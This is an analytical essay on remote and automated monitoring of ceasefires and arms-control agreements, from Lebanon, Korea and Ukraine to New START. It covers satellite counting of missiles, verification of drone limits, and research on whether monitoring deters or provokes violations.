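The Security Council decided in August 2025 to end UNIFIL's mandate on 31 December 2026 and gave the force a year to withdraw. In June 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM) started a mechanism to monitor Lebanon in real time. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. DEEPENS ROLE IN LEBANON* describes its purpose as informing decision-makers in Washington. The mechanism may well detect more than UNIFIL's peacekeepers do, but the peacekeepers report to the Security Council, and Lebanon can cite their figures in public.

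The truce that followed the 2026 fighting was in trouble by August. Israel was bombing the Ali al-Taher ridge above the town of Nabatieh, and control of the ridge had become a flashpoint before the next round of talks, according to Al-Monitor's *US general meets Lebanon’s army chief as ceasefire with Israel teeters* (2026). Satellites and drones can easily show who is on a ridge, so the dispute is about who has a right to be there.

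### Drones between the two Koreas

The Korean armistice of 1953 left a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide, and both armies watch it with their own equipment. The US-led UN Command supervises the southern half. Small drones can cross the zone without being stopped. On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones flew into the South, and one entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korean forces fired about 100 rounds but brought none down. The South then sent its own drones over the North.

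After an investigation, the UN Command concluded in January 2023 that both Koreas had broken the armistice by sending drones across the border. Unlike the SMM, it was willing to name violators, even South Korea, which it was there to defend. But it had no power to punish anyone, and North Korea does not recognise its authority.

The two Koreas had tried to prevent such incidents with a 2018 military agreement that barred drones within 10 to 15 kilometres of the line, depending on the sector. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023 after the North launched a spy satellite. The North then abandoned it, and the South suspended the rest in June 2024.

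In October 2024 North Korea accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets. South Korea's military would not confirm or deny it. Much of the evidence emerged only when South Korean prosecutors investigated the flights after President Yoon Suk Yeol had lost office. In November 2025 they charged Yoon, alleging that the flights were meant to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. He denied wrongdoing. Radar might have shown that the drones came from the South, but not why anyone had sent them. In January 2026 the North reported more flights, and this time the South's government denied that its military was responsible and began investigating civilians.

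### What the quieter truces had in common

| Truce | Who ran the sensors | What they watched | Who acted on the findings | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai passes, 1976–1980 | United States | Two mountain passes | Both governments and a UN force | Few violations, then a peace treaty |
| Nicosia, since 2005 | UN | A narrow buffer zone | UN officers, with both armies | Minor incidents but no war |
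| Tiran, planned in 2022 | Multinational force | A strait | Egypt and Israel, with the force | Peace held; the change met delays |
| Eastern Congo, since 2013 | UN contractor | Armed groups and a border | UN and Congolese troops | Rebels returned and took Goma |
| Mali, 2013–2023 | UN and European contingents | A vast area of the north | UN troops, within limits | Mission expelled, fighting resumed |
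| Karabakh, 2021–2024 | Russia and Turkey | A line of contact | Russian peacekeepers, who stood aside | Azerbaijan took the territory |
| Gaza, since 2025 | United States; Israel separately | A small territory and a disputed line | No body able to enforce the truce | Less fighting, continued strikes |
| Southern Lebanon, since 2024 | UN; Israel and the US separately | The border area and its airspace | A US-led committee | War in 2026, then a shaky truce |
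| Korea, since 2022 | Each army | A demilitarised zone | UN Command, without the North | Drone flights but no war |

Sinai and Nicosia had some of the simplest equipment in the table. In both places, the two sides preferred the truce to another war and had accepted the monitors, who watched a small area and dealt with officials on both sides. In Sinai, the country that ran the sensors also had the influence to make its findings matter. Charap and colleagues compare remote sensing to giving a referee "better binoculars". Gaza has excellent remote sensing, but the parties have not yet let anyone in to act as referee.

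Korea shows that a truce can last without much agreement about monitoring, because each side also fears the damage a war would do. That fear may explain much of the quiet in Cyprus and Sinai too.

The success rate of truces with sensors does not show how much the sensors helped, because monitors are not sent to conflicts at random. Suppose that 50 of 100 truces are easy to keep and 80 per cent of those last, while the other 50 are hard to keep and 30 per cent of those last. If 40 of the easy truces and 10 of the hard ones have sensors, and the sensors have no effect, 35 of the 50 truces with sensors will last, compared with 20 of the 50 without, so the sensors will appear to have nearly doubled the success rate.

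The bias can also make monitoring look harmful. The UN often sends missions where governments and armed groups cannot keep the peace alone, as in Congo and Mali. If the sensors in the example went to 40 hard truces and 10 easy ones, the results would be reversed, and the same useless equipment would seem to wreck ceasefires. Neither bias can be corrected with nine cases chosen because they are well known. The cases are better evidence of how monitoring fails, since in Karabakh and Gaza we can follow what happened after monitors saw a violation.

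## Can the same tools verify arms agreements?

Sensors can verify some arms agreements from a distance, and the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them for this from 1972. Truce monitors mostly look for events, such as a shot or a convoy, whereas an arms agreement may limit how many weapons a country has, restrict where it keeps them, or ban an activity such as nuclear testing. A country could keep an extra missile in a shed for years without causing any event that monitors could detect.

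No government can expect to find every hidden weapon. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. This standard suits large nuclear arsenals, where a few extra missiles change little. It is harder to meet in a ceasefire, because a few hidden howitzers could destroy a village.

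### What satellites can count

Treaties call a country's own satellites and other intelligence equipment its "national technical means". As early as 1965, some American officials thought these could verify limits on missile launchers without inspectors, according to a declassified study released by the National Reconnaissance Office in 2025. The first US-Soviet agreements, SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979), followed this approach. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains that the agreements counted launchers rather than warheads because Moscow refused the inspections that counting warheads would require.

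Missile silos are easy to count from orbit. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how researchers outside government found 320 new silos in China in 2021. Satellites collect the images automatically and software can flag new construction, but analysts still have to decide what the construction is for.

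The treaties also made satellite monitoring easier. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or other "national technical means" of verification. Under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, a country that scrapped a bomber had to cut up the fuselage and leave it in the open for at least 60 days.

New START allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could help check the number of missiles and bombers, but inspectors had to count the warheads. They chose a missile at a base, the hosts showed them its front section with the warheads under a cover, and they counted the bumps in the cover. If the hosts said one of the objects was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Inspections “More Intrusive” under New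 START* describes similar checks on objects inside bomb bays.

Each country could make ten such visits a year to bases with deployed weapons and eight to other sites, such as storage and repair facilities. The earlier START I treaty had allowed more inspections, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that one visit to a base under New START accomplished as much as two under START I.

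### Flights, test-ban stations and seals

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that American and Soviet aircraft should photograph each other's territory. Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it took effect ten years later. It lets member states fly unarmed aircraft over one another with cameras that can show details about 30 centimetres across. Officers from the observed country travel on board, and every member can obtain the pictures. Countries without spy satellites therefore get images that both sides accept as genuine.

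Little about Open Skies Treaty flights is automated, since people plan the route, operate the cameras and interpret the images. The host country gets at least 72 hours' notice, which is enough time to move vehicles under cover. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so the flights no longer cover the two largest nuclear powers.

The network that monitors the nuclear test ban is much more automated. It has over 200 seismic and infrasound stations, according to Dando and colleagues, as well as underwater microphones and stations that sample the air for radioactive material. Software makes a first list of events, and analysts correct it. Vibrations can show that an explosion happened, but only radioactive traces can prove it was nuclear. A station in Japan picked up such traces 55 days after North Korea's test in February 2013.

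The test-ban treaty would also let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event. It is not yet in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

Very small nuclear tests are harder to detect. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes software that estimates a test's power from the gamma rays its fission products give off, but someone would have to get a detector close enough to measure them. Satellite images of preparations could help establish when the test took place.

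The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras and seals to check that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Cameras photograph storage halls between inspections, and software can pick out the images in which something moved. Electronic seals record when anyone opens them, and some of the equipment sends data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. Morić and Korda report that the IAEA also compares radar satellite images to find undisclosed activity at nuclear sites.

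Inspectors still have to measure the material before they seal it, because an intact seal doesn't show what is inside a drum. If a seal breaks, they have to find out why. The host can also remove the equipment. Iran took down 27 IAEA cameras in June 2022, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

### After New START

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States and Russia carried out eighteen inspections a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, which also ended the regular exchange of data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

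According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), President Trump then called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty, and Russian officials promised to stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon arms-control official, objects that Russia's offer included no verification.

Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

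Each country now depends on its own satellites and other intelligence. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation, the US State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not carried out any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda see this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect serious cheating. But the State Department also thought that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, so remote monitoring apparently could not rule out a small violation.

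### How to inspect a missile from orbit

Morić and Korda propose that the United States and Russia keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and replace inspectors with satellites. Each side would have to display its weapons to the other's satellites, an arrangement Morić and Korda call "cooperative technical means".

Suppose Russia has declared that a missile in a particular silo carries four warheads. The United States chooses this silo and a time when one of its satellites will be overhead. It tells Russia too late for the crew to change the load. The crew opens the silo, removes the missile's front section and uncovers the reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads through the atmosphere. The satellite photographs the cones, and American analysts count them and compare the number with the declaration.

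Monitoring bomber bases would rely more on artificial intelligence, which would find, classify and count bombers in radar images. Once the sky was clear, the system would direct a higher-resolution optical satellite to photograph codes painted on the aircraft. Inspectors could then check remotely whether each bomber was at its declared base.

It is unclear whether commercial satellite images, which have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, are sharp enough for the missile inspection. In one picture of a submarine with open hatches, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or seals to keep out water. Government satellites can take sharper pictures. In 2019 Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts worked out that an American spy satellite had taken it at a resolution of 10 centimetres or better.

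Satellites could also watch for crews loading missiles in secret. Loading an SS-18, a large Russian missile, took about 12 hours, so two evenly spaced passes a day would be just enough to catch it if both produced usable images.

A satellite can't tell a real warhead from a dummy. Morić and Korda accept this, but argue that a satellite's warhead count still sets an upper limit, because a country gains little by displaying more warheads than it has. The limit applies only to the missile on display, and only until the crew closes the silo.

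The number of checks therefore matters. Suppose a country has 300 missiles and has put extra warheads on 30 of them. If the other side inspects ten at random, it has a 66 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 30. If only three missiles carry extra warheads, the chance is 10 per cent, and fifty inspections would raise it to 42 per cent. Morić and Korda expect remote inspections to allow more checks because they disturb a base less than a visit does.

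Mobile launchers are harder to verify. Under New START, the host country had an hour to lock down the base after an inspection was announced, and Russia often used that hour to drive launchers out. Satellites could count the launchers left at the base, but the total would remain uncertain.

Some specialists have wider objections. Albertson (2026) wants a new treaty to focus on inspections and information sharing rather than numerical limits, which is almost the reverse of the FAS proposal. Trajectory Magazine's *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (2019) warns that people trust an algorithm's findings less when they don't understand how it reached them. That would matter if the United States relied on a computer's classification to accuse Russia of moving a bomber. The painted codes would help here, because Russian officials could read them in the same image.

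Morić and Korda admit that their system would at first be less likely to detect cheating than one with inspectors. It would still be better than the present arrangement, under which neither side has to show the other anything. Its main advantage is political, because it would not require Russia to let Americans into its nuclear bases, which Russia has objected to doing. Nobody yet knows whether Russia would agree to open its silos for American satellites.

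### Checking a store of howitzers

Suppose an army declares 48 howitzers under a ceasefire and agrees to keep them all in one store, away from the line of contact. Monitors visit, count the guns and check their serial numbers against the declaration. They then attach a tag to each gun, such as the radio-frequency tags that Grand-Clément lists, with a seal that breaks if someone removes the tag.

After that, sensors can watch the store. A buried fibre-optic cable around the perimeter detects vehicles, and a camera films the gate. Morić and Korda suggest cheaper measures for nuclear stores that would work here too. Monitors could lay metal chains across the access road, and a radar satellite would later show if a truck had moved them. They could also have the army block the doors with concrete, so that removing anything would require a crane.

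The monitors also send a drone on surprise visits to count the guns and read the numbers painted on top of them, which the army has to leave uncovered. If they decide at random each morning whether to fly, with a one-in-seven chance of going, they have a 37 per cent chance of catching a gun that is missing for three days. The cable and camera should catch most of the absences the drone misses, so the drone is mainly useful for checking that nobody has fooled or disabled them.

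Satellite images would be a poor substitute for close inspection. According to a table that Morić and Korda reproduce from a 1996 US government brief, detecting artillery takes a resolution of about 1 metre, but identifying its exact type takes 15 centimetres. Even in drone images, a good dummy can look like a real howitzer. Inspectors therefore have to return from time to time and read the tags on the weapons at close range. The SMM's monitors visited stores of withdrawn weapons in Ukraine and often found some of the weapons missing.

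These checks apply only to the weapons that the army declared. Suppose it had 60 howitzers, declared 48 and hid the other 12 in barns. The monitors would find 48 tagged guns in the store, just as they would if the army had only 48. They could not detect the hidden guns this way, however often they repeated the check.

Monitors have to look for undeclared weapons elsewhere. They can compare the declaration with wartime satellite images, or ask for access to a suspicious building. The tags help because any untagged howitzer outside the store is a violation, whatever the true total.

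Random searches are less promising. If the 12 guns are in separate barns and monitors search 1 per cent of the barns in the area, they have an 11 per cent chance of finding at least one gun. Searching 10 per cent raises the chance to 72 per cent. But if all 12 are in one large barn, searching 10 per cent of the barns gives only a 10 per cent chance.

Finding nothing may not settle whether a country is complying either. According to a paper for the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German arms-control specialists, it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles left. Inspectors had unlimited access and were looking for missiles about 11 metres long. Politics also influences whether a government decides that another has broken a treaty, according to a 1985 study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

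### Why drones are hard to limit

Nuclear treaties worked partly because the weapons were large, few and unlike anything civilians own. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that agreements on smaller and more mobile nuclear weapons would need stricter verification than New START. Small drones are a far more extreme case. Ukraine reported making about 2.2 million drones in 2024, more than 3,000 times the number of missiles and bombers New START let each side deploy.

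Workers can assemble a small attack drone in an ordinary room, largely from parts sold to hobbyists. If each one takes up 40 by 40 by 15 centimetres, more than 1,000 fit in a six-metre shipping container. Tagging the drones would not help much, because an army might lose thousands a month even in legitimate training, and monitors would have to tag all the replacements. Many models also have civilian uses, and someone can turn a farmer's quadcopter into a weapon by attaching a grenade, then reverse the change by removing it.

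Limits on autonomy are harder still to verify, because a drone that needs a pilot to choose each target may differ only in its software from one that can choose its own. An inspector could compare a drone's software with an approved version, but the army could install different software as soon as the inspector left. Armies would also resist showing their code to anyone who might pass its weaknesses to the enemy.

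Testing a drone's behaviour might not reveal whether it can attack without its pilot's approval. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. A drone could similarly wait for approval during a demonstration and attack without it in combat. Inspecting the processor gives only a weak clue, because a drone may use the same chip to recognise landmarks when someone jams its satellite navigation.

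Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that verification problems could make agreements on artificial intelligence infeasible even where governments agree on the rules. For drones at a ceasefire, negotiators could avoid part of the difficulty by choosing rules that monitors can check from outside. They could limit the number of large drones that need runways and hangars, since satellites can count them much as they count bombers. For small drones, banning flights in a particular area is more practical than limiting how many an army may own. Monitors who detect one in the forbidden area don't need to know how many others there are or what software it runs, although they may still have to find out who launched it.

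## Does being watched make the parties comply, or provoke them?

Ceasefires with outside monitors tend to last longer than those without. It is less clear whether the monitors are the reason, and little evidence shows that adding drones and cameras makes armies fire less. Monitoring can even cause violations, such as shots at the monitors' equipment.

### How monitoring might keep a truce alive

Virginia Page Fortna, an American political scientist, set out the usual case for monitoring in *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and *Peace Time* (2004). Monitors can deter violations by making them more damaging to the side that commits them, reassure each side that the other is keeping the truce, and stop an accident from restarting the war.

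Deterrence depends on somebody reacting to what the monitors report. A foreign government might withhold weapons, or a general might discipline a battery commander. Dando and colleagues suggest giving the media maps of recorded explosions, since leaders may want to avoid public blame.

Reassurance works only if the monitors would have noticed a violation. Suppose a general thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy means to keep the truce. An honest enemy has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a month without a recorded violation. With poor sensors, a cheating enemy has an 80 per cent chance of doing the same, so a clean month raises the general's confidence only to 63 per cent. With good sensors the cheat's chance falls to 30 per cent, and a clean month raises the general's confidence to 82 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative.)

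Good sensors can also destroy confidence by revealing that an enemy is cheating. Verjee's *The processes, practices, and consequences of international ceasefire monitoring* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, cites political scientist Dan Lindley's argument that greater transparency does not necessarily increase trust between opponents.

Accidents matter because soldiers shoot back. Suppose that each shot, or each noise that a crew mistakes for a shot, draws an average of *m* shots in reply. If *m* is below 1, a single false alarm leads on average to *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = *m*/(1 − *m*) shots, which is nine if *m* is 0.9 and one if *m* is 0.5. If *m* is 1 or more, the expected number has no limit. Monitors who persuade crews to wait for a telephone call before replying can therefore prevent a lot of shooting, even if they never deter the first shot.

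### Do monitored ceasefires last longer?

Fortna studied ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to 1998. She counted each pair of main opponents separately, which gave her 48 cases, and recorded how long each peace lasted. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk of war resuming at a given time among the ceasefires that have lasted until then, so she could include ceasefires that were still holding when the data ended. She also controlled for other influences, such as how costly the war was, how decisively it ended and how evenly matched the opponents were.

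In Fortna's data, peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions all appeared to help. According to Verjee, ceasefires with monitors also lasted longer in the same data. Fortna's result for demilitarised zones is encouraging for automated monitoring, because an empty strip is easy to watch. Any soldier's presence there is a violation, which is not necessarily true in an ordinary village.

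In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005), Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen disputed Fortna's conclusion. They found that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outside powers had pressed the two sides to stop before the fighting had shown which was stronger. After accounting for this, they found little evidence that stronger agreements made ceasefires last longer.

Govinda Clayton and Valerie Sticher reported in 2021 that monitored ceasefires in civil wars last longer, the same pattern Fortna had found. Verjee's dissertation also cites later work by Clayton in which the presence of third-party monitors correlated more strongly with durability than any other factor. The number of cases is much larger than in Fortna's studies, since one count lists 2,107 ceasefires between 1989 and 2018.

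Studying more cases doesn't remove selection bias. Researchers can control for the length of a war or the balance of forces, but they can't measure whether leaders sincerely wanted peace. Sincere leaders are probably more willing to let monitors in, and supporters of monitoring rely on this when they argue that accepting monitors signals good faith. If they are right, some of the correlation between monitoring and compliance comes from that good faith and would exist without monitors. Conciliation Resources' *Ceasefire monitoring* (2021) adds that ceasefires and monitoring missions differ so much that it is hard to generalise about what works.

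These statistics also provide very little evidence about machines. Most of the missions in Fortna's data relied on people with binoculars and vehicles, and a study that records only whether a ceasefire had monitors cannot show what effect cameras had.

A better test would compare stretches of the same front before and after monitors installed cameras, ideally with the order of installation chosen at random. Researchers would need a count of violations that doesn't depend on the new cameras, and distant seismometers could provide one for heavy shells. As long as the seismic network stayed the same, a fall in recorded explosions near the new cameras would be good evidence that the cameras had changed behaviour.

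### Why better detection may not deter anyone

A simple model shows what deterrence requires. A violation pays if

*G* > *p* × *a* × *r* × *C*

Here *G* is what the violator gains and *p* is the probability that monitors detect the violation. If they detect it, *a* is the probability that they attribute it to the right side. If they attribute it, *r* is the probability that somebody responds, and *C* is what the violator loses from that response.

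Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 10, *C* is 100, *a* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1. If monitors detect 30 per cent of violations, the expected loss from committing one is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 1.5. New sensors that raise detection to 90 per cent would triple that loss to 4.5, and perfect detection would raise it to 5. Both figures are below *G*, so the violator would still gain.

If governments also respond to half of the attributed violations instead of a tenth, the expected cost rises to 22.5, which exceeds the gain from the violation. With the old sensors, the same response would raise the expected cost to only 7.5, which is not enough to deter it. The better sensors therefore deter the violation only if *r* rises above about 0.22. They may also improve attribution, but even if *a* rose to 0.9, the expected cost with the original weak response would be 8.1, which is still too low.

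False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a side that expects blame whatever it does has less reason to comply. If monitors record a violation against an innocent side with probability *f*, then committing one raises that side's expected penalty by (*p* − *f*) × *a* × *r* × *C*. With *f* at 0.5, that increase falls from 22.5 to 10, which is no more than the violation is worth.

The cost *C* also depends on who responds. Verjee and Sticher think that criticism from a violator's own supporters, though rare, would have mattered more in Ukraine than criticism from its opponents. They also want any new mission to decide in advance how it will respond to violations and what would make it escalate.

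Some violations hardly fit the model, because the person who gains is not the one who is punished. Sticher's 2022 typology classifies some violations as strategic, meaning that leaders order or approve them to gain a military advantage. Others are retaliatory, or come from factions trying to wreck their leaders' policy, or arise from local quarrels. Sanctions on a government may matter little to a mortar crew with a grudge, but they can still deter the crew indirectly if the government disciplines it. Monitors can help by telling the government which unit fired.

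Monitoring can also reduce the gain from an attack by removing the element of surprise, even if nobody imposes a penalty. If early warning cut *G* from 10 to 4, the expected loss of 4.5 would be enough to deter the attack. This probably helped in Sinai, where an army crossing the passes would have lost much of its advantage once the sensors reported it. But warning won't stop a government that expects to win even without surprise, as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed.

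### Violations that monitoring may cause

Sticher and Verjee's *Do Eyes in the Sky Ensure Peace on the Ground?* (2023) is the most detailed study of whether sensors improve compliance. It examines the SMM in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion and considers what drones and cameras could add to each of Fortna's three mechanisms. Images might persuade outside governments to punish violations. A side could show peaceful intent by accepting the equipment and not interfering with it. When an incident threatened to escalate, the mission could give commanders better information than rumours from the front.

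The equipment let the mission see far more, but Sticher and Verjee found that it had little effect on how the parties behaved. Verjee's dissertation attributes this partly to problems with access to data and partly to the parties' ability to adapt. It also notes that sophisticated tools achieve little when third parties are unwilling or unable to act on violations. This matches the model's prediction for a mission that raises *p* while *r* stays close to zero. A single case with so little follow-up can't show how the same cameras would affect a truce in which governments punished violations.

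Verjee has since argued that monitoring can itself cause violations. *Theorizing conflict opponent noncompliance from ceasefire monitoring* (2025) proposes four ways this might happen. The paper is theoretical and has no new data, and Verjee accepts that nobody knows how common such violations are. Verjee's other 2025 paper, *How surveillance motivates new violence*, proposes four ways that apply to remote sensing. It draws on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, and applies the theory to the SMM. Both papers include testing the monitors' equipment among the four.

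One motive for firing where monitors will record the shots, or for attacking the monitors' equipment, is to send the enemy a message. An army can show what it is able and willing to do without attacking enemy troops, which would risk immediate retaliation. The monitors then pass on the message in their report.

An army may also want to influence where the monitors go. Monitors tend to go where there is shooting, so a commander who wants to move howitzers unseen could order some rifle fire 20 kilometres away. Violence can also help a neglected armed group get attention in peace talks, if the monitors report to the mediators.

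A third motive is to test the sensors. A unit could fire three mortar rounds from different places and see which ones appear in the next day's report. Verjee's earlier research on missions in Kosovo and South Sudan found that gaps in monitors' reports reveal the limits of their coverage. A commander might run such a test to cheat later, or to learn whether monitors would catch the enemy doing the same. A commander with unruly troops might even want them to see that the monitors miss nothing.

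A party may also test the response by committing a small violation, waiting to see whether anyone punishes it, and then trying a larger one. In the model, this is how the party finds out *r*. A mission that lets small violations pass may therefore encourage larger ones, which is a reason to respond to some of the small ones early, even if only with a telephone call.

The other three mechanisms apply only to monitoring by machines. Sensors make new violations possible, and soldiers are more willing to shoot at a camera than at a person. Sensors can also devalue ordinary patrols, and give parties a reason to attack where the equipment is out of action and only patrols remain. Finally, soldiers who jam or shoot at a monitor's drone get practice they can later use against the enemy.

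There is good evidence that monitoring provokes minor violations, since soldiers in eastern Ukraine attacked the OSCE Special Monitoring Mission's drones for years. But this effect is partly true by definition, because soldiers can only attack monitoring drones where monitors use them. The attacks may even be a benefit if soldiers who would have fired at a patrol fire at a camera instead. The evidence that the monitors' drones made either army better at attacking drones is weaker, because both armies already had plenty of enemy drones to practise on.

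Interviews with monitors are also a poor guide to why soldiers fired. The people who gave the orders would know more, although they might not tell the truth. Researchers could also check violation records, because different motives should produce different patterns. If soldiers are testing a new camera, small violations near it should be frequent in the first weeks and then decline. If a commander is creating a diversion, rifle fire should increase in one place just before heavy weapons move in another.

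Verjee argues that monitoring can cause violations as well as prevent them, but accepts the general finding that monitored ceasefires last longer.

### The reply from the seismologists

Dando and colleagues cite Sticher and Verjee's result in their case for seismic monitoring. They agree that sensors can't make up for a bad agreement or for leaders who want to fight, but they argue that political will may not be enough either. A truce can collapse even when both governments want it, because each assumes the worst about an unexplained explosion or because local troops carry out a reprisal nobody ordered. Quick, trusted information could help leaders in Moscow and Kyiv contain such incidents, as long as both want to.

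Seismometers also avoid some of the problems Verjee describes, since monitors can keep them out of soldiers' reach. Dando and colleagues add that each side has a reason to keep the stations on its own territory working, because those are the most likely to detect enemy attacks. They accept that one side could still stage an attack and blame the other. A party could also test a seismic network by firing a few shells, as it could a camera.

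The disagreement is partly about how much shooting comes from local incidents and how much from orders or tolerance at the top. If most of it is local, fast information could prevent much of it. The sudden drop in recorded violations in eastern Ukraine in July 2020 suggests that commanders there could have stopped most of the firing earlier if they had wanted to. Dando and colleagues show convincingly that seismometers can detect attacks, but they give no example of a ceasefire that held because of seismic monitoring. Their argument is most persuasive for a truce that both governments already want to keep.

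### When a mistake could restart the fighting

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile into Pakistan during routine maintenance. Pakistan's air force tracked the missile until it came down near the town of Mian Channu, where it damaged property but killed nobody. The two countries had renewed their ceasefire in Kashmir a year earlier and had a military hotline, but India did not publicly admit the mistake for two days. Pakistan complained that India had failed to warn it immediately.

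Pakistan's sensors detected a real missile and traced it to the right country, yet retaliation would have been a disastrous mistake. Better sensors reduce false alarms, but they can't show that a launch was an accident.

False alarms are more dangerous when they come from a trusted monitor, because a general may doubt a report from a nervous sentry but believe one from an international mission. If the mission sends automatic alerts to both armies, each alert should therefore be marked as unconfirmed. The words "ceasefire violation" may give an officer a reason to fire, so "possible explosion, cause unknown" is safer because it gives the officer a reason to telephone the other side.

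Soldiers can also mistake a monitor's aircraft for an enemy one. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew that had tried and failed to reach its commanders mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. A small drone is easier to misidentify than an airliner, particularly if both armies use the same commercial models to drop explosives. Even soldiers who recognise a monitor's drone may suspect that its pictures will help the enemy's gunners. Announcing flights in advance reduces the danger but gives troops time to hide what the monitors are looking for.

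Losing a drone is less likely to start a war than losing a crewed aircraft. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested this in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He had national security professionals play several versions of the same crisis game, in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The teams that lost a drone responded with more restraint. Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey experiment and historical cases, and calls the pattern "remote-controlled restraint".

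Real incidents fit the pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, and the United States protested but did not retaliate with force.

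The games are less informative about ceasefires because their players were deciding how to react to the loss of their own country's aircraft. A monitor's drone usually belongs to a third party with no army nearby. Restraint also has a drawback. Verjee argues that soldiers have less reason to hold their fire if nobody retaliates for an attack on a drone.

Whether drones reduce the overall danger depends on how many more incidents they cause and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose a mission with crewed aircraft loses one every two years, and each loss has a 20 per cent chance of setting off serious fighting. That is an average of 0.1 serious escalations a year. If a mission with drones loses 12 a year and each loss has a 0.5 per cent chance, the average is 0.06. If the chance is 1 per cent, the average is 0.12, slightly worse than with crewed aircraft. These figures are invented, and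 they leave out the risk to aircrew, which is a strong reason to prefer drones either way.

### Should penalties be automatic?

Automatic penalties would fix the weak response in the deterrence model. If every attributed violation led to a sanction, *r* would be 1, and with the improved sensors the expected penalty would be 45. Governments could not excuse their allies or lose interest, and a party would gain nothing by testing them.

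An automatic penalty is dangerous because it would also apply to mistakes. Suppose a mission processes 50 incidents a day and wrongly blames a party in one of every 1,000. An automatic system would then punish an innocent party about every 20 days, and that party might retaliate or leave the agreement. The penalty would also have applied to India's stray missile, where the finding would have been correct but the launch was an accident.

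Automatic penalties also give people more reason to stage an attack. The 28-point peace plan for Ukraine that emerged from the United States in November 2025 would have cancelled Ukraine's security guarantee if Ukraine launched a missile at Moscow or St Petersburg "without cause". Under such a rule, Ukraine could lose its main protection because of one faked or misattributed missile. Any penalty that a few saboteurs can trigger should therefore be small.

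The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran handled this better, because people decided whether to make an accusation and there was time to negotiate before the penalty took effect. A government that accused Iran of serious violations could notify the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Iran's friends couldn't block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

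A ceasefire could use the same order. Software would send alerts, people would decide whether a violation had occurred, and a confirmed violation would automatically trigger a penalty. This would keep most of the deterrence, because governments could not ignore a confirmed violation, but a software error could not trigger a penalty by itself.

Human confirmation helps only if the person has time and some independent evidence. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. A monitor who has only seconds to decide and sees only the software's classification will probably approve the alarm. The monitor should be able to see the raw recordings, check a second kind of sensor and call someone near the site.

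Delaying a sanction by a few days usually does little harm, because it hurts the violator about as much when it comes. But if tanks are crossing a buffer zone, the army on the other side needs to know immediately, and it doesn't need a finding from the monitors before it defends itself. A system can therefore send warnings within seconds and still take several days to decide on penalties. The inquiry needs a deadline, after which the monitors' finding stands even if one side has boycotted the process. Otherwise the accused party could delay the penalty for months.

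Hotlines are useful during the wait because an officer can explain an accident or order a unit to stop. India and Pakistan have one between their directors of military operations, and on 10 May 2025 a call between the two settled a ceasefire after four days of fighting. But a hotline works only if both sides answer, and North Korea stopped taking the South's routine calls in April 2023.

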